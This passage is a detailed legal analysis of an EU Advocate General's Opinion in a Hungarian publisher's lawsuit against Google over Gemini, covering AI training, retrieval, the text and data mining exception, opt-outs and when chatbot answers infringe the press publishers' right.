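Reports of what the Commission said about the technology are harder to reconcile. Courthouse News reports that the Commission's lawyers urged the judges to separate training from what a model produces. They said that detecting patterns across large datasets is not in itself reproduction, although the assessment depends on how the system works in practice. *First AI case on copyright* instead reports that the Commission mostly supported the publisher on the substance. According to the paper, the Commission dismissed as irrelevant Google's explanation that even the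 training data represent articles only as tokens (small units of text) and vectors (lists of numbers).

Both positions could be correct, because analysing a text is different from storing it. Software can usually turn tokens back into the original text, so a tokenised article in a training dataset may still be a copy. It is less clear whether the values inside a trained model can count as a copy.

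One of the Commission's reasons was that small companies cannot be expected to know these technical details or challenge an AI provider's account of them. This is a fair concern about evidence, but it does not make the details legally irrelevant. Another suggestion at the hearing would address the concern more directly by requiring Google, which knows how its systems work, to prove that they do not reproduce publishers' content or communicate it to the public. This would help Like Company considerably, because it has produced only one example.

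Szpunar asked Google about where training took place. Guadamuz (2026) recounts in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* that the discussion began with the Rome II Regulation, which determines which country's law applies to non-contractual claims. Google accepted that the relevant law was that of Hungary, where Like Company was seeking protection, but argued that this law could not cover training abroad.

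Szpunar then suggested that a court might have to assess all the actions leading to an infringement together. He cited the Court's *Acacia* ruling on design rights and compared the situation to copying a book without permission in one country and distributing it in another. Google's lawyers replied that copying and distribution involve separate rights, which a court must examine separately. They relied on *Austro-Mechana*, a ruling on cloud storage, but Szpunar objected that it concerned private copying.

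A combined assessment might have given Like Company a way to bring training abroad under EU law, since Gemini displayed its answers to people in the EU. According to *First AI case on copyright*, the general view at the hearing was that the process should be treated as a whole.

Guadamuz thought this would be a serious mistake. In his view, a better comparison than the distributed book is a person who reads a copy in one country and then recites or summarises it in another. He argues that a trained model "does not contain any copies as such". That goes too far, because models can memorise passages, but his case for separating the acts does not depend on it. With retrieval, an answer may come entirely from a live web page that played no part in training, so whether the training was legal may have no bearing on whether the answer is.

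Guadamuz also noticed that Szpunar used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably at one point in the hearing. Critics had found much the same confusion in the Budapest court's request. Eight months later, Szpunar distinguished them in the Opinion, discussing training in one part and how the chatbot uses articles to answer questions in another.

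## Why the Advocate General would leave the training questions unanswered

Szpunar would reject Questions 2 and 3 because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, and because he does not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that Article 15 covers. Either objection would make the questions hypothetical in this lawsuit. Another publisher could overcome the first with better evidence, but not the second, which would exclude training from the press publishers' right altogether.

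### Proving what Google used

The Budapest court's request does not identify any Like Company article that Google used to train Gemini, though Google may well have used some, since developers collect text from much of the open web and the Balaton site is free to read. Gemini's dolphin answer does not show that Google trained it on the dolphin article, because Gemini could have fetched the article when the user asked about it, and the article probably appeared too late to be in the training data.

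A publisher could look for evidence of training by turning off web search, giving the model the opening of an article and asking it to continue. If the model produced a long, distinctive passage almost word for word, training would be the obvious explanation. But models mostly memorise texts that occur many times in their training data, such as famous speeches. They would rarely memorise a story that appeared once on a regional news site, so a failed test would be weak evidence that the story was not used in training.

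The publisher's server logs would show visits from Google's bots but not what Google did with the pages, since the same bots also collect pages for Google Search.

KIberblick reports that Szpunar also refers to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, when he discusses how rightholders can check whether developers respect their opt-outs. The Act requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data, but this may not help a small publisher much. Under the Act's recitals, a provider can list its main data collections and describe its other sources in general terms, so the summary need not name balatonkornyeke.hu. The requirement also took effect only in August 2025, more than a year after the period covered by Like Company's claim.

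Google's own records would be the best evidence. Under the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, a court can order a party to produce evidence it controls, but only if the other side has already presented reasonably available evidence to support its claim. A publisher without such evidence may therefore be unable to get the order.

This is a problem for publishers, but it does not make Szpunar wrong about admissibility, because the Court of Justice does not investigate the facts of a national lawsuit. The Budapest court can still look for evidence and could refer new questions if it found some.

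### Whether training is an "online use"

The European Copyright Society also treats "online use" as defining the scope of the press publishers' right. Szpunar's reading of the phrase fits the purpose of Article 15 fairly well. Lawmakers had in mind aggregators and monitoring services, which deliver news content to their customers. A developer training a model processes articles on its own computers, without delivering anything to readers at that stage. Retrieval, which Szpunar accepts as an online use, is different because the chatbot fetches an article to answer someone using the service at that moment.

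But the wording can be read differently, because a developer often collects the articles from the web and may do so to build an online service. The text and data mining exception in Article 4 also weakens his reading, because it lists the press publishers' right among the rights it limits. Lawmakers would hardly have needed to exempt mining from that right if copying an article for analysis could never infringe it.

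One possible reply is that some mining takes place as part of an online service, for example when a media monitoring company scans the day's articles for mentions of a client. The exception would still have a purpose even if training fell outside Article 15. Szpunar's reading is therefore defensible, but the Court could reasonably reject it.

This point is also a little odd as a ground for refusing to answer. Whether training is an online use depends on what Article 15 means, so a Court that adopted Szpunar's reasoning would be interpreting Article 15 while formally declining to rule on training. Other publishers would then find it hard to bring training claims under that article, even with excellent evidence. If the Court relied only on the lack of evidence in this lawsuit, it would leave open whether training is an online use.

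### Training outside the EU

Szpunar still gives a partly provisional view on the substance of the training questions, "for the sake of completeness", as KIberblick quotes him. His discussion covers protected works in general, so it could matter to novelists and record companies, who have no rights under Article 15.

The Advocate General considers whether EU law can protect works from training outside the EU. Copyright is traditionally territorial, so each country's law covers acts in that country. If Google copied a Hungarian article in an American data centre, US law would normally determine whether the copying was legal, and a US court might treat it as fair use, a flexible exception to copyright.

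The AI Act partly addresses Like Company's objection that developers could escape EU law by moving their servers. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and the Act's recitals apply this duty regardless of where the training took place. But the European Commission enforces the duty as a regulator, and the duty does not give Like Company an infringement claim in Budapest.

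For Gemini's answers, which Google displays to people in the EU, Szpunar examines territory separately and concludes that Article 15 may legitimately apply.

### Which steps make copies

Szpunar concludes that using protected works to train an LLM involves reproducing them. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, the developer usually copies the content into a dataset, formats it, and processes it while training and testing the model. The first step is the easiest to classify because a file containing the full text of an article is plainly a copy of it.

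Google's argument about tokens barely changes this, because software must have an article's text before it can turn it into tokens.

Bonadio and colleagues take the opposite view from Szpunar, arguing that training as such is not reproduction because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix an author's protected expression. They accept that more evidence about the technical steps would be valuable. Their argument is stronger for adjusting the model's values than for preparing the dataset, because downloading and storing an article could still count as reproducing it.

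It is much harder to say whether a trained model is itself a copy. Nobody can find an article in a particular group of the model's values, and most articles probably can't be recovered from it at all. But if a model can produce a long passage without access to the web, its values must contain enough information to reconstruct that passage. EU law defines reproduction broadly enough that this might qualify. A court could treat a model as a copy of only the texts it can reproduce.

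The answer could also affect the territorial dispute. If a model trained in the United States contained a copy of a Hungarian article, installing the model on a server in the EU would make another copy there. The publisher would no longer need to show that EU law applies to the American training. But it would have to show that the model had memorised its article, which Like Company has not done.

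### Why the exception generally applies

Szpunar finds that training involves reproduction. He concludes from the wording, context and purpose of the text and data mining exception that it generally allows developers to make these copies without permission.

The definition of text and data mining gives this view considerable support, since training is an automated process that adjusts a model to the patterns in a large body of text. Critics can object that the developer wants a machine that writes, not information about language, but recital 18 of the CDSM Directive mentions the development of new applications and technologies as one purpose of mining, so producing a commercial product does not seem to rule out the exception.

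The AI Act is probably the best contextual argument that the exception in Article 4 of the CDSM Directive covers AI training. It requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect opt-outs made under Article 4, which would make little sense if that article had nothing to do with training. The think tank CEPA reports that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, has also insisted that the exception covers training. The European Parliament was meanwhile exploring whether to make developers license copyrighted content.

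According to the law firm William Fry, Like Company argues that its case falls outside the exception because the training caused economic harm and did not serve legitimate scientific research. The research argument is weak because Article 4 is open to companies as well as researchers. Economic harm is more relevant, but mainly to the three-step test.

The exception still does not cover every kind of unlicensed training, as The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) also argues. KIberblick reports two limits that Szpunar draws from Article 4:

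- Developers need lawful access. They may not collect texts from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (online collections of unauthorised copies), or get round technical protection.
- They must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepts both robots.txt and Google-Extended, a setting in that file that Google provides for refusing AI training.

Szpunar thinks a reservation in a website's terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers, the bots that collect web pages, can reliably interpret it. A sentence that a crawler could not interpret in 2023 might therefore be a valid opt-out today, so a court would have to determine what crawlers could do when the developer collected the page. He considers uniform standards the ideal solution and says they are coming.

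### The three-step test

Under EU law, the exception must also pass the three-step test, which comes from international copyright treaties. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Szpunar finds that allowing training under Article 4 meets all three requirements.

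The academic paper *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* concludes the opposite, that applying the exception to generative uses is incompatible with the test. It argues that a chatbot's answers can be functional substitutes for the original works and so interfere with their normal exploitation.

The exception can meet the requirement of a special case even though it covers an enormous number of texts and developers may want to copy almost everything on the open web. It limits the purpose of the copying and the sources a developer may use, and it lets rightholders opt out, so a court can describe it as a defined case.

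Normal exploitation is a more serious problem for Szpunar's position. According to Schrepel, he states in point 122 of the Opinion that a market for training licences already exists, and in point 135 that free training would reduce licensing revenue. It seems doubtful that an exception letting developers take for free what some publishers already sell would leave normal exploitation unaffected.

Lost fees alone cannot settle the matter. Every exception removes some fees that a rightholder might otherwise have charged, so hardly any exception would survive if that were enough. The opt-out also lets a publisher refuse free training and offer a licence instead, if developers respect it and the publisher can afford to use it.

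The argument about substitutes has some force too, but it is partly about the model's answers rather than its training. If an answer follows an article so closely that nobody needs the original, then under Szpunar's own approach the publisher may have a claim over the answer. A model might also draw readers away from news sites without copying any particular article. Szpunar observes in point 130 that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such, and that would apply to this kind of loss.

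The test forbids only unreasonable prejudice to rightholders, so it allows some harm. In point 137, Szpunar says that individual licensing would carry considerable transaction costs (the costs of finding rightholders and negotiating with them). A developer that needs millions of texts could not easily make a separate deal for each one. But these costs do not necessarily justify paying nothing. Schrepel notes that, according to point 151, a tariff, or standard price for everyone, may be preferable to individual deals where transaction costs are high.

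Schrepel also counts 34 points in the Opinion that make claims about markets, 18 of them without a source. He does not think the missing sources make the claims wrong, and he describes several as standard. But figures on licensing revenue would have been more convincing than general statements for a test that depends on how much training harms rightholders.

### Whether an infringing answer makes the training unlawful

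Szpunar suggested at the hearing that a court might assess training and answers together, which could have made training abroad part of the same infringement as an answer displayed in Hungary. Guadamuz feared that this would let courts treat the statistical patterns in a model as copies of its training data. A court could then rely on what happened during training to find that an answer reproduced an article, without establishing that the answer contained any of the article's protected expression. Any later use of a model might count as an extension of its training. He also pointed out that the original copying may have been lawful where it took place, and he thought Google's separation of training from answers was consistent with *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English ruling about an image generator.

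His objection is persuasive as long as it does not rule out using a chatbot's answers as evidence. If a chatbot with no web access repeats most of an article, its answer may help prove that the developer trained the model on that article. But the answer does not prove that the training was illegal, because the developer may have had a licence or met the conditions of the exception.

The Opinion largely separates training from answers, as Guadamuz wanted. Szpunar considers the territorial reach of EU law separately for each, and neither of his two factors for judging Gemini's use of an article concerns how Google trained the model. On this approach, an infringing answer would not by itself make the training unlawful, nor would the answer be excused because the training was lawful.

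### What Like Company would lose

If the Court follows Szpunar, it will not rule on whether Google needed permission to train Gemini on Like Company's articles. The Budapest court will still have to deal with that part of the claim. Besides overcoming the problems of proof and territory, Like Company would have to argue, against Szpunar's view, that training is an online use. It cannot rely on copyright, which is a broader right, in the case as it stands because it does not claim copyright in the articles.

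Like Company would probably lose little in practice if the Court left the training questions unanswered. Its only example most likely came from retrieval, and its complaint about Gemini's answers would continue. Publishers with large archives would lose more, since they would have to wait for another case to learn whether developers need licences. But they would also avoid a binding ruling that the exception generally covers training, which is how Szpunar would answer the questions if the Court took them.

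## The first test: how the chatbot obtained the article

The first of Szpunar's two factors for judging Gemini's use of an article is the access test, which concerns how the chatbot obtained the article. The test determines the legal treatment of copies that users never see.

### Why retrieval counts as an online use

According to KIberblick, Szpunar treats retrieval, unlike training, as an online use, so the press publishers' right applies to it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Opinion describes how the chatbot retrieves a publication from the publisher's website, reuses it to generate an answer and provides that answer to the user. The chatbot does this over the internet at the user's request, much as a media monitoring company searches the day's papers for a client.

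Copying done before anyone asks a question is harder to classify. A search engine collects pages in advance, and a chatbot may draw on that collection. On its own, this collecting looks rather like gathering training data. The difference is presumably that the copy is later used to answer a particular user's request.

Szpunar also finds that the use in this lawsuit is "not manifestly free" under Article 15(1). This means that the exclusions for links, very short extracts and private use do not obviously defeat the claim, although the Budapest court could still find that one of them applies. Bonadio and colleagues argue that summaries based on retrieval fall outside Article 15(1) if they paraphrase content within the limits of a very short extract. Even if that is right, it helps Google defend the answer more than the technical copy, because a system may copy a whole article to write two sentences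 about it.

### Servers outside the EU

A prompt typed in Hungary might be sent to a data centre inside or outside the EU. Szpunar nevertheless concludes that Article 15(1) "may legitimately regulate the matter" under the principle of territoriality. The case is linked to the EU because Google Ireland offers Gemini to people there, Like Company is a Hungarian publisher, and the disputed prompt asked for a summary in Hungarian.

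Szpunar had taken a broad view of territory before, in *Grand Production*, a case about the online retransmission of television broadcasts. According to The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, he suggested that a member state's copyright law could apply if people in the EU could access the protected content, even if the original broadcast was aimed at a country outside the EU. The Court never decided the case because the national court withdrew its questions, so his Opinion is good evidence of how he thinks but not of what the law is.

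Access from the EU is a sensible reason to apply EU law to Gemini's answers, but a weaker reason to apply it to technical copies, since nobody in Hungary can open a copy held in the memory of an American server. Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that a court must examine each act separately. On that approach, US law might govern a technical copy made in Ohio even if EU law governed the answer.

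Szpunar discusses territory before he distinguishes technical copies from answers, which suggests that he treats retrieval as a single use for territorial purposes. The Court would probably have to do the same for the access test to have much effect, because a chatbot provider could otherwise avoid the test by fetching articles from outside the EU.

### Where copies can arise

In a typical system, an article such as the one about dolphins could be copied at several stages:

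1. Google's bots visit the site and store the page, so that Google Search can find it later.
2. When someone asks a question, the chatbot's software obtains the text of the page, either from that store or by fetching the page again. A new fetch puts another copy in a server's memory.
3. The software removes menus and advertisements, divides the text into passages and places some or all of them in the LLM's input as tokens.
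4. The system may keep the text after the reply is finished, for example to handle a follow-up question in the same conversation.

Google has not disclosed which of these steps Gemini took with the dolphin article. Szpunar says only that retrieval "may involve the making of technical reproductions of press publications". A system that used only the headline and a line of text from the search results would copy far less than one that loaded the full page.

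According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, however, Google argues in its pleadings that Gemini generates its responses from processed training data, without storing or retrieving copies of the original content. That could be true of a reply that involves no web search. But it is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that Gemini collects data through Google Search, or with the Court's press release, which describes retrieving online articles as how the chatbot usually answers questions about the news.

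Even a short-lived technical copy can be a reproduction. The IPKat cites another advocate general's remark that incidental copies are still copies, and suggests that it is a useful pointer for AI training. It also doubts that Like Company's reliance on a publisher's right rather than copyright affects whether copying took place. The advocate general's remark fits retrieval even better than training, since the LLM's input may contain the article's full text.

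A more recent judgment might give Google a counterargument. APA-OTS's *EuGH-Urteil schwächt Rechte der Kunstschaffenden in Europa* (2026), an Austrian press release, criticizes the Court of Justice for denying the reproduction right any independent role when users share protected content on online platforms. If storing a work only to display it has no separate significance, Google could argue that only Gemini's answers matter. But the comparison is loose, because a video platform stores an upload to show that same upload, while Gemini copies an article to write something else. The press release also comes from an interested party on the creators' side, and the ruling it describes was about music royalties.

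### When a technical copy is free

Szpunar regards technical copies as "legally relevant or freely permitted", depending on how the chatbot got access to the article.

The Court's press release does not name the exception that permits the other copies. Google relies on two exceptions, one for temporary copies (Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive) and one for text and data mining.

The text and data mining exception is the more likely basis for the test. At the start of the Opinion, Szpunar lists the relevant legislation. He includes only two provisions of the InfoSoc Directive, on reproduction and making available, and omits the rule on temporary copies. He does quote Article 4 of the CDSM Directive, which applies only to "lawfully accessible" material. A test based on unlawful access follows quite naturally from that wording.

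The rule on temporary copies would probably lead to a more complicated test than Article 4, under which a court can look at the copy on its own. The rule requires a copy to be transient or incidental, to form an essential part of a technical process and to have no independent economic significance. Unless the copy serves only to transmit something across a network, it must also enable a lawful use. Whether Gemini's use was lawful might depend on what its answer took from the article, in which case a court could not judge the copy without judging the answer too.

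Article 4 applies only if reading one article to answer one question counts as text and data mining. The legal definition is probably wide enough to include this, since it lists patterns, trends and correlations only as examples. A publisher could object that a system that retells an article is passing on its content rather than analysing it. That fairly describes some answers, but a court can apply the exception to the copy used for analysis and judge the answer separately.

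### When access is unlawful

Under the access test, a technical copy counts in law if the chatbot obtained the publication unlawfully. According to the press release, this means in particular bypassing effective technical measures, such as a paywall, that restrict scraping (automated copying by bots) or access to the publication.

Schrepel reports that, in point 234, Szpunar describes chatbots that circumvent access restrictions as threatening publishers while adding little value. For example, if a publisher sells subscriptions, a chatbot that gets past the paywall can give away what the publisher charges for.

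The better reading of the press release is that a publisher can show infringement of the reproduction right by proving either unlawful access or an answer that takes too much, even though the release states that infringement "depends on two factors" and joins them with "and". Schrepel, Rijo and KIberblick all present the factors as alternatives. The structure of the Opinion supports this reading, since Szpunar examines the technical copies and the answer under separate headings, as two possible reproductions.

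Suppose a chatbot gets past a paywall, copies an article about a hospital closure and tells the user only the closing date. The date is a fact that anyone may repeat, so the answer reproduces nothing protected. But the chatbot's copy of the article would still infringe the reproduction right. It would not infringe the right of making available, which depends on what the chatbot shows users.

Such a claim might be hard to prove, because the user never sees the technical copy and a bare date could have come from another source. The publisher would need server logs or the provider's records to show how the chatbot got access to the article. Damages might also be small if the answer replaced few subscriptions.

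### Paywalls, bot blocks and robots.txt

Article 6(3) of the InfoSoc Directive already defines effective technical measures. The definition covers technology designed to prevent or restrict acts the rightholder has not authorised. A measure is effective if the rightholder controls the use of the work through access control, encryption, copy control or a similar process that achieves its protective purpose. This cannot mean that the measure must be unbreakable, because then nobody could be liable for breaking one.

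A paywall clearly fits this definition if the publisher's server withholds the text until a subscriber logs in. A server that detects unwanted bots and withholds pages from them probably fits too, even if a bot could get in by pretending to be an ordinary browser.

Many paywalls are less secure than that. Some send the full text to every visitor's browser and only hide it on the screen. Others let search engines' bots through so that subscribers-only articles still appear in search results. Since Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, a publisher that opens its paywall to be found in Google Search may also supply the text that Gemini uses later. In that case, Google would not have circumvented the paywall. The publisher could still argue that it gave access for search alone. The press release leaves some room for this argument, because the words "in particular" make circumvention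 the main example of unlawful access rather than the only one.

A similar copyright question is pending about websites that block visitors from countries where a work is still protected. Mondaq's *Anne Frank Fonds case AG opinion on copyright territoriality and borderless technology* criticises the advocate general in that case for leaving unclear how sophisticated such a block must be. However, the website operator there needs a good block to avoid liability, whereas a news publisher needs one to gain protection, and the Court might reasonably demand less of a small publisher than of a company trying to escape a claim.

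Robots.txt is harder to fit into the definition because it is only a request that bots stay away. A bot that ignores it receives the page like any other visitor. In *VG Bild-Kunst*, a 2021 ruling on showing images from other websites inside a frame, the Court held that rightholders could limit their consent to framing only through effective technical measures. The Court was concerned that people who post links could not otherwise tell whether a rightholder objected. A request looks insufficient by that standard, but the concern has less force for bots because robots.txt is designed for them to read automatically.

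Szpunar mentions robots.txt in point 227 alongside "other measures designed to block those bots", so he may regard it as a technical measure. But that passage is about what a publisher loses by blocking bots, so treating the phrase as a ruling on effectiveness would be risky.

The opt-out may give publishers a better argument. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid reservation against training under Article 4. If the same exception permits technical copies during retrieval, a valid reservation should withdraw that permission too. A chatbot that ignored the file would then be copying without permission, whether or not the file could have stopped it. This argument seems more convincing than calling robots.txt an access control, but it works only if the access test is based on Article 4 and the Court applies the opt-out to retrieval in the same way as to training.

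The reservation would also have to cover the specific use at issue. KIberblick notes that a new shared robots.txt signal, which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect, applies to training but not to grounding. A publisher that used only this signal would therefore have left its articles open to grounding.

### Whether an open page implies consent

Google also argues that publishers who leave their articles open on the web implicitly consent to chatbots using them. This would be a much stronger defence than the text and data mining exception, because consent could cover the chatbot's answer as well as the technical copy. A free news site might then have no claim, however closely Gemini followed its articles.

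Like Company distinguishes consent to search from consent to the chatbot, as Inside Privacy also reports, and the distinction makes commercial sense. According to Schrepel's summary, Szpunar observes in point 159 that the web rested on a bargain in which sites let bots crawl their pages in return for traffic. A publisher that accepted this bargain did not necessarily agree to let a chatbot answer readers, who may then never visit the site.

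His main reply to Google, in point 227, is that the same bots serve its search engine and its chatbot, so blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". A publisher may therefore leave its pages open because it wants to be found, and its failure to block the bots is poor evidence that it agrees to anything else. (Schrepel thinks the same fact undermines Szpunar's later claim that publishers are in a strong bargaining position.)

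The Court's earlier case law also makes implied consent difficult to establish. In *Soulier and Doke*, a 2016 ruling about a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books, the Court accepted that an author's consent could be implicit but set strict conditions. The author had to know about the future use and how to prohibit it. A publisher that put an article online before chatbots could search the web would not have known about this use. Even a publisher that knew might have been unable to refuse without risking its place in search results.

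Szpunar's reply is weaker against companies that run separate bots for search and for AI. If a publisher could block the AI bot without losing search traffic, not blocking it would mean a little more. Even then, the publisher might never have heard of the bot.

How much point 227 matters for Google depends partly on Google-Extended, the robots.txt setting that Szpunar accepts as an opt-out from training. Google introduced it in September 2023, after the dolphin article appeared. If the setting also lets a publisher refuse retrieval for Gemini without affecting search, Google has a better argument about later articles, but it would still have to show that a publisher's failure to opt out amounts to agreement.

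Szpunar's Opinion 16 days later in *Streamz*, a case about Belgian rules on payments to press publishers, was consistent with this view. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considers that the right does not apply when publishers themselves make their publications available on an online service, but that a service provider's reuse of a publication already online is an autonomous act within the publisher's exclusive right. A publisher that puts an article on the web can therefore still object to what others do with it. Both Opinions are his, so *Streamz* shows that his view is settled, but not that the judges share it.

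An open page can be free to copy even if its publisher has not consented, because the freedom to make the technical copy comes from an exception in the law. That exception covers only copying. If a free news site has neither blocked the bots nor validly opted out, it will usually have no claim under the access test. Google can still be liable for what Gemini's answer takes from the article, because it does not have implied consent as a defence.

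## The second test: what the answer takes from the article

Even if Gemini obtained an article lawfully, its answer can infringe the press publishers' right. Under Szpunar's answer test, the chatbot may report the facts in an article it has retrieved. But the answer is a reproduction if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, and reuses so much of it that someone who has read the answer no longer needs the original.

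Under the test as worded in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Opinion, the same answer must meet both conditions. A court might recognise the source of an answer that borrows one distinctive phrase, but the user still has plenty of reason to open the article. If an answer instead expresses every fact in its own way, the user may have no reason to open the article, but the answer has taken nothing that the right protects.

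### Facts and form of expression

Suppose a newspaper in Szeged reports on a morning when the trams weren't running. The article opens with a nurse who walked four kilometres to her shift. It then explains that an overhead cable broke at six, quotes the operator's promise to restore service by noon, and ends by listing the three earlier failures that year.

If Gemini answers that a cable broke at six and that trams should run again by noon, it takes only facts from the article. An answer that simply listed every fact in the article would probably be allowed too, even though few people would then open the article. It would be much riskier for an answer to begin with the nurse, go through the same scenes in the same order and end with the earlier failures, even if Gemini had reworded every sentence.

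Rijo reports that Szpunar thinks an answer can still fall under the law even if it paraphrases the article. According to KIberblick, in practice summarising the facts is allowed, but retelling the article close to its text is not. If new wording were always enough to avoid infringement, the right would be nearly useless against an LLM, which can reword a whole article within seconds. Translations would also be allowed, although they keep almost everything about the article except its language.

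The answer test goes further than the Budapest court's request, which concerns text "partially identical" to a publisher's website, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary. Google argues that Gemini did not produce identical copies, according to Inside Global Tech, another Covington blog, but that argument would not be enough under this test.

The line between facts and form is hard to apply because a journalist's choice of facts is part of how an article tells its story. The nurse's walk happened, so anyone may mention it. The order of events may also be obvious. Most reports of a road accident say what happened, where, who was hurt and what the police think, so an answer in that order has not necessarily taken anything from a particular report. A court should probably give more weight to choices that another journalist would have been unlikely to make. A long feature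 would then have more protection than a four-line item based on a police statement.

The second condition also needs care because many readers want only the facts from an article. Someone who wants to know the score no longer needs the match report after reading "2–1". If lost visits were enough, publishers would in effect own the news. The press release avoids this by distinguishing an answer that only relates facts from one that reuses the form of expression. The publisher has to show that the answer replaces the article by retelling it, which is harder than showing that the answer satisfied the reader.

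The test therefore addresses only part of the publishers' complaint. In point 2 of the Opinion, Szpunar describes their fear that AI summaries may replace articles, reduce publishers' revenue and eventually threaten their viability. A purely factual summary can have all these effects without infringing. According to Schrepel, Szpunar suggests in point 233 that chatbot answers may instead foster synergy with the press. The Opinion has little evidence for this. Schrepel found only one figure behind its claims about the market, a marketing site's statistic on searches that end without a click, which Google disputes. A court doesn't need market data to compare an answer with an article, but such data would matter for judging how well the test protects publishers.

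### What protecting the investment means

Szpunar limits the right to the form of expression to protect the investment in a publication without giving publishers a monopoly on the news. But protecting the form only partly protects the investment. A reporter may spend three months establishing that a hospital falsified its waiting lists and an afternoon writing the article. Under the answer test, Gemini could report the falsification to anyone who asked on the day of publication, and the newspaper could object only if the answer also followed the way the article told the story.

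He has little choice, because recital 57 of the CDSM Directive excludes "mere facts" from protection without an exception for facts that were expensive to uncover. Such an exception would also be hard to justify. If a newspaper could stop online services from repeating what it had discovered about a hospital, patients who relied on those services might not hear about it.

Google could argue, conversely, that the test gives publishers too much protection. Rights that protect an investment usually cover the thing the investor made and leave others free to imitate it. For example, a record producer's right covers a recording, so a band that makes its own recording of the same song does not infringe it, however similar the result sounds. (The songwriter has a separate copyright.) By analogy, an LLM that writes new sentences has made its own version of the story, and the publisher should be able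 to object only to sentences the LLM copied. Szpunar's treatment of paraphrase brings the publishers' right closer to an author's copyright, which covers close adaptations.

This is a serious objection, and the Court could reasonably narrow the test to copied wording. The main argument against doing so is practical. Lawmakers wanted the right to be effective. In 2019, a service had to copy an article's words to reuse it easily, but an LLM can now do this without copying them.

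### The rulings behind the test

The requirement that the form be recognisable closely resembles the rule in the Court's 2019 *Pelham* ruling, about a two-second rhythm that a German hip-hop producer sampled from a Kraftwerk recording. The Court held that the producer of the original recording could object even to a very short sample, unless the new track used it in a modified form "unrecognisable to the ear". Szpunar was the advocate general in that case too, and had proposed a stricter rule without this limit. In December 2025, in *Mio and konektra*, a case about furniture, the Court also made recognisability part of the test for copyright infringement.

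*Pelham* supports the view that changing copied material does not automatically avoid infringement. It applies less well to paraphrase, because a modified sample still contains part of the original recording, while a reworded answer may contain none of the original sentences. It would also be too strict if applied without changes to the press, because a single recognisable sentence would then infringe.

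The requirement that the user no longer needs the original has closer parallels in the case law on databases, where EU law also protects the maker's investment. *Innoweb* (2013) concerned a search engine for car advertisements that passed its users' queries on to other sites. The Court noted that these users no longer needed the home page or search form of the site that held the advertisements, which could cost that site advertising income. In *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), another case in which Szpunar advised, the Court required a risk that the maker would not recover its investment. A free news site funded by advertising has much the same problem as the car site in *Innoweb*. But the database right protects collections of information, while Article 15 leaves the information in an article free, so the comparison supports the concern about substitution more than the focus on form.

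The Court's best-known ruling on short newspaper extracts, *Infopaq* (2009), is less helpful to Like Company. According to Verfassungsblog, the Court held that even eleven words may be a reproduction if they reflect originality. But the ruling concerned authors' copyright, which Like Company does not claim. Article 15 does not mention originality, and it exempts very short extracts. A journalist might therefore win a copyright claim over eleven original words when the newspaper would lose a claim under Article 15.

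### How the test fits "very short extracts"

The exemption for very short extracts serves much the same purpose as the answer test, so the two usually lead to the same result. For example, a five-word phrase from the tram report is a very short extract, and a reader who sees it still needs the report.

They can differ for longer quotations. Suppose Gemini repeats two paragraphs of a 3,000-word investigation word for word. That is probably too long for the exemption, so Google should need the publisher's permission. But the user has read only a small part of the investigation and still needs the original for the rest. If a court applied the answer test literally, the publisher would lose, and online services could take much more than lawmakers exempted.

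A court could avoid this by using the second condition only for paraphrases and applying the statutory exemption to word-for-word copying. This would fit Article 15 better, because the reproduction right covers copies "in whole or in part" and has no condition about whether anyone still needs the rest. The press release does not distinguish between paraphrases and word-for-word copying.

The opposite problem arises with very short news items. If a chatbot repeats a complete 25-word item, nobody needs to read the original, yet 25 words might count as a very short extract. The publisher's best reply is that an extract is part of a text, so a service that takes the whole item has not taken an extract.

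### Whether word prediction makes a difference

The Budapest court also asked whether it matters that a chatbot only predicts the next word. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Google maintains any similarity to Like Company's content is incidental. Courthouse News reports that Google's lawyer told the judges the model "constructs text probabilistically".

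That may be a fair description of an answer based on training alone, but a retrieved article is part of the LLM's input and affects which words it predicts. If the answer follows the article closely, the article is a much better explanation than coincidence. The LLM still predicts one word at a time, but that is only how it produces the copy.

Prediction matters more if the chatbot did not retrieve the article. The chatbot might then produce a familiar sentence by chance, or repeat a passage it memorised in training. The answer test does not directly cover either situation, and a publisher would first have to show that the sentence came from its article.

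### Making the article available to the public

One answer can be enough for a reproduction, but the right of making available requires more because it concerns public access. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, a chatbot generally infringes this right when an article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in its answers to users' queries on the subject. The form must be recognisable to the same extent as for reproduction, so the publisher has to pass the answer test first. This is a good reason to consider Question 4 before Question 1, as the European Copyright Society suggested.

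The reuse probably has to be systematic because the Court's case law defines "public" as an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential recipients. A reply in a private chat reaches one person, but the right covers access at a time each person chooses, so people do not have to see the text together. If everyone who asks about the trams in Szeged gets a close retelling of the newspaper's report, Gemini is offering that report to anyone who asks. If only one user in a hundred gets it, because LLMs choose words partly at random, the other 99 have not had access to it.

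Much depends on which queries a court counts. Most people would ask why the trams are not running, and might get two sentences of facts. Someone who named the newspaper and asked for a detailed account of its report might get a close retelling every time. The publisher could argue that this makes its report available to anyone who asks that way. The Court has often held that the possibility of access is enough, whether or not people use it. Google could reply that hardly anyone makes such requests. The publisher has the better argument if the detailed request is a natural one, but its argument is weaker if it took a long series of prompts to get the text.

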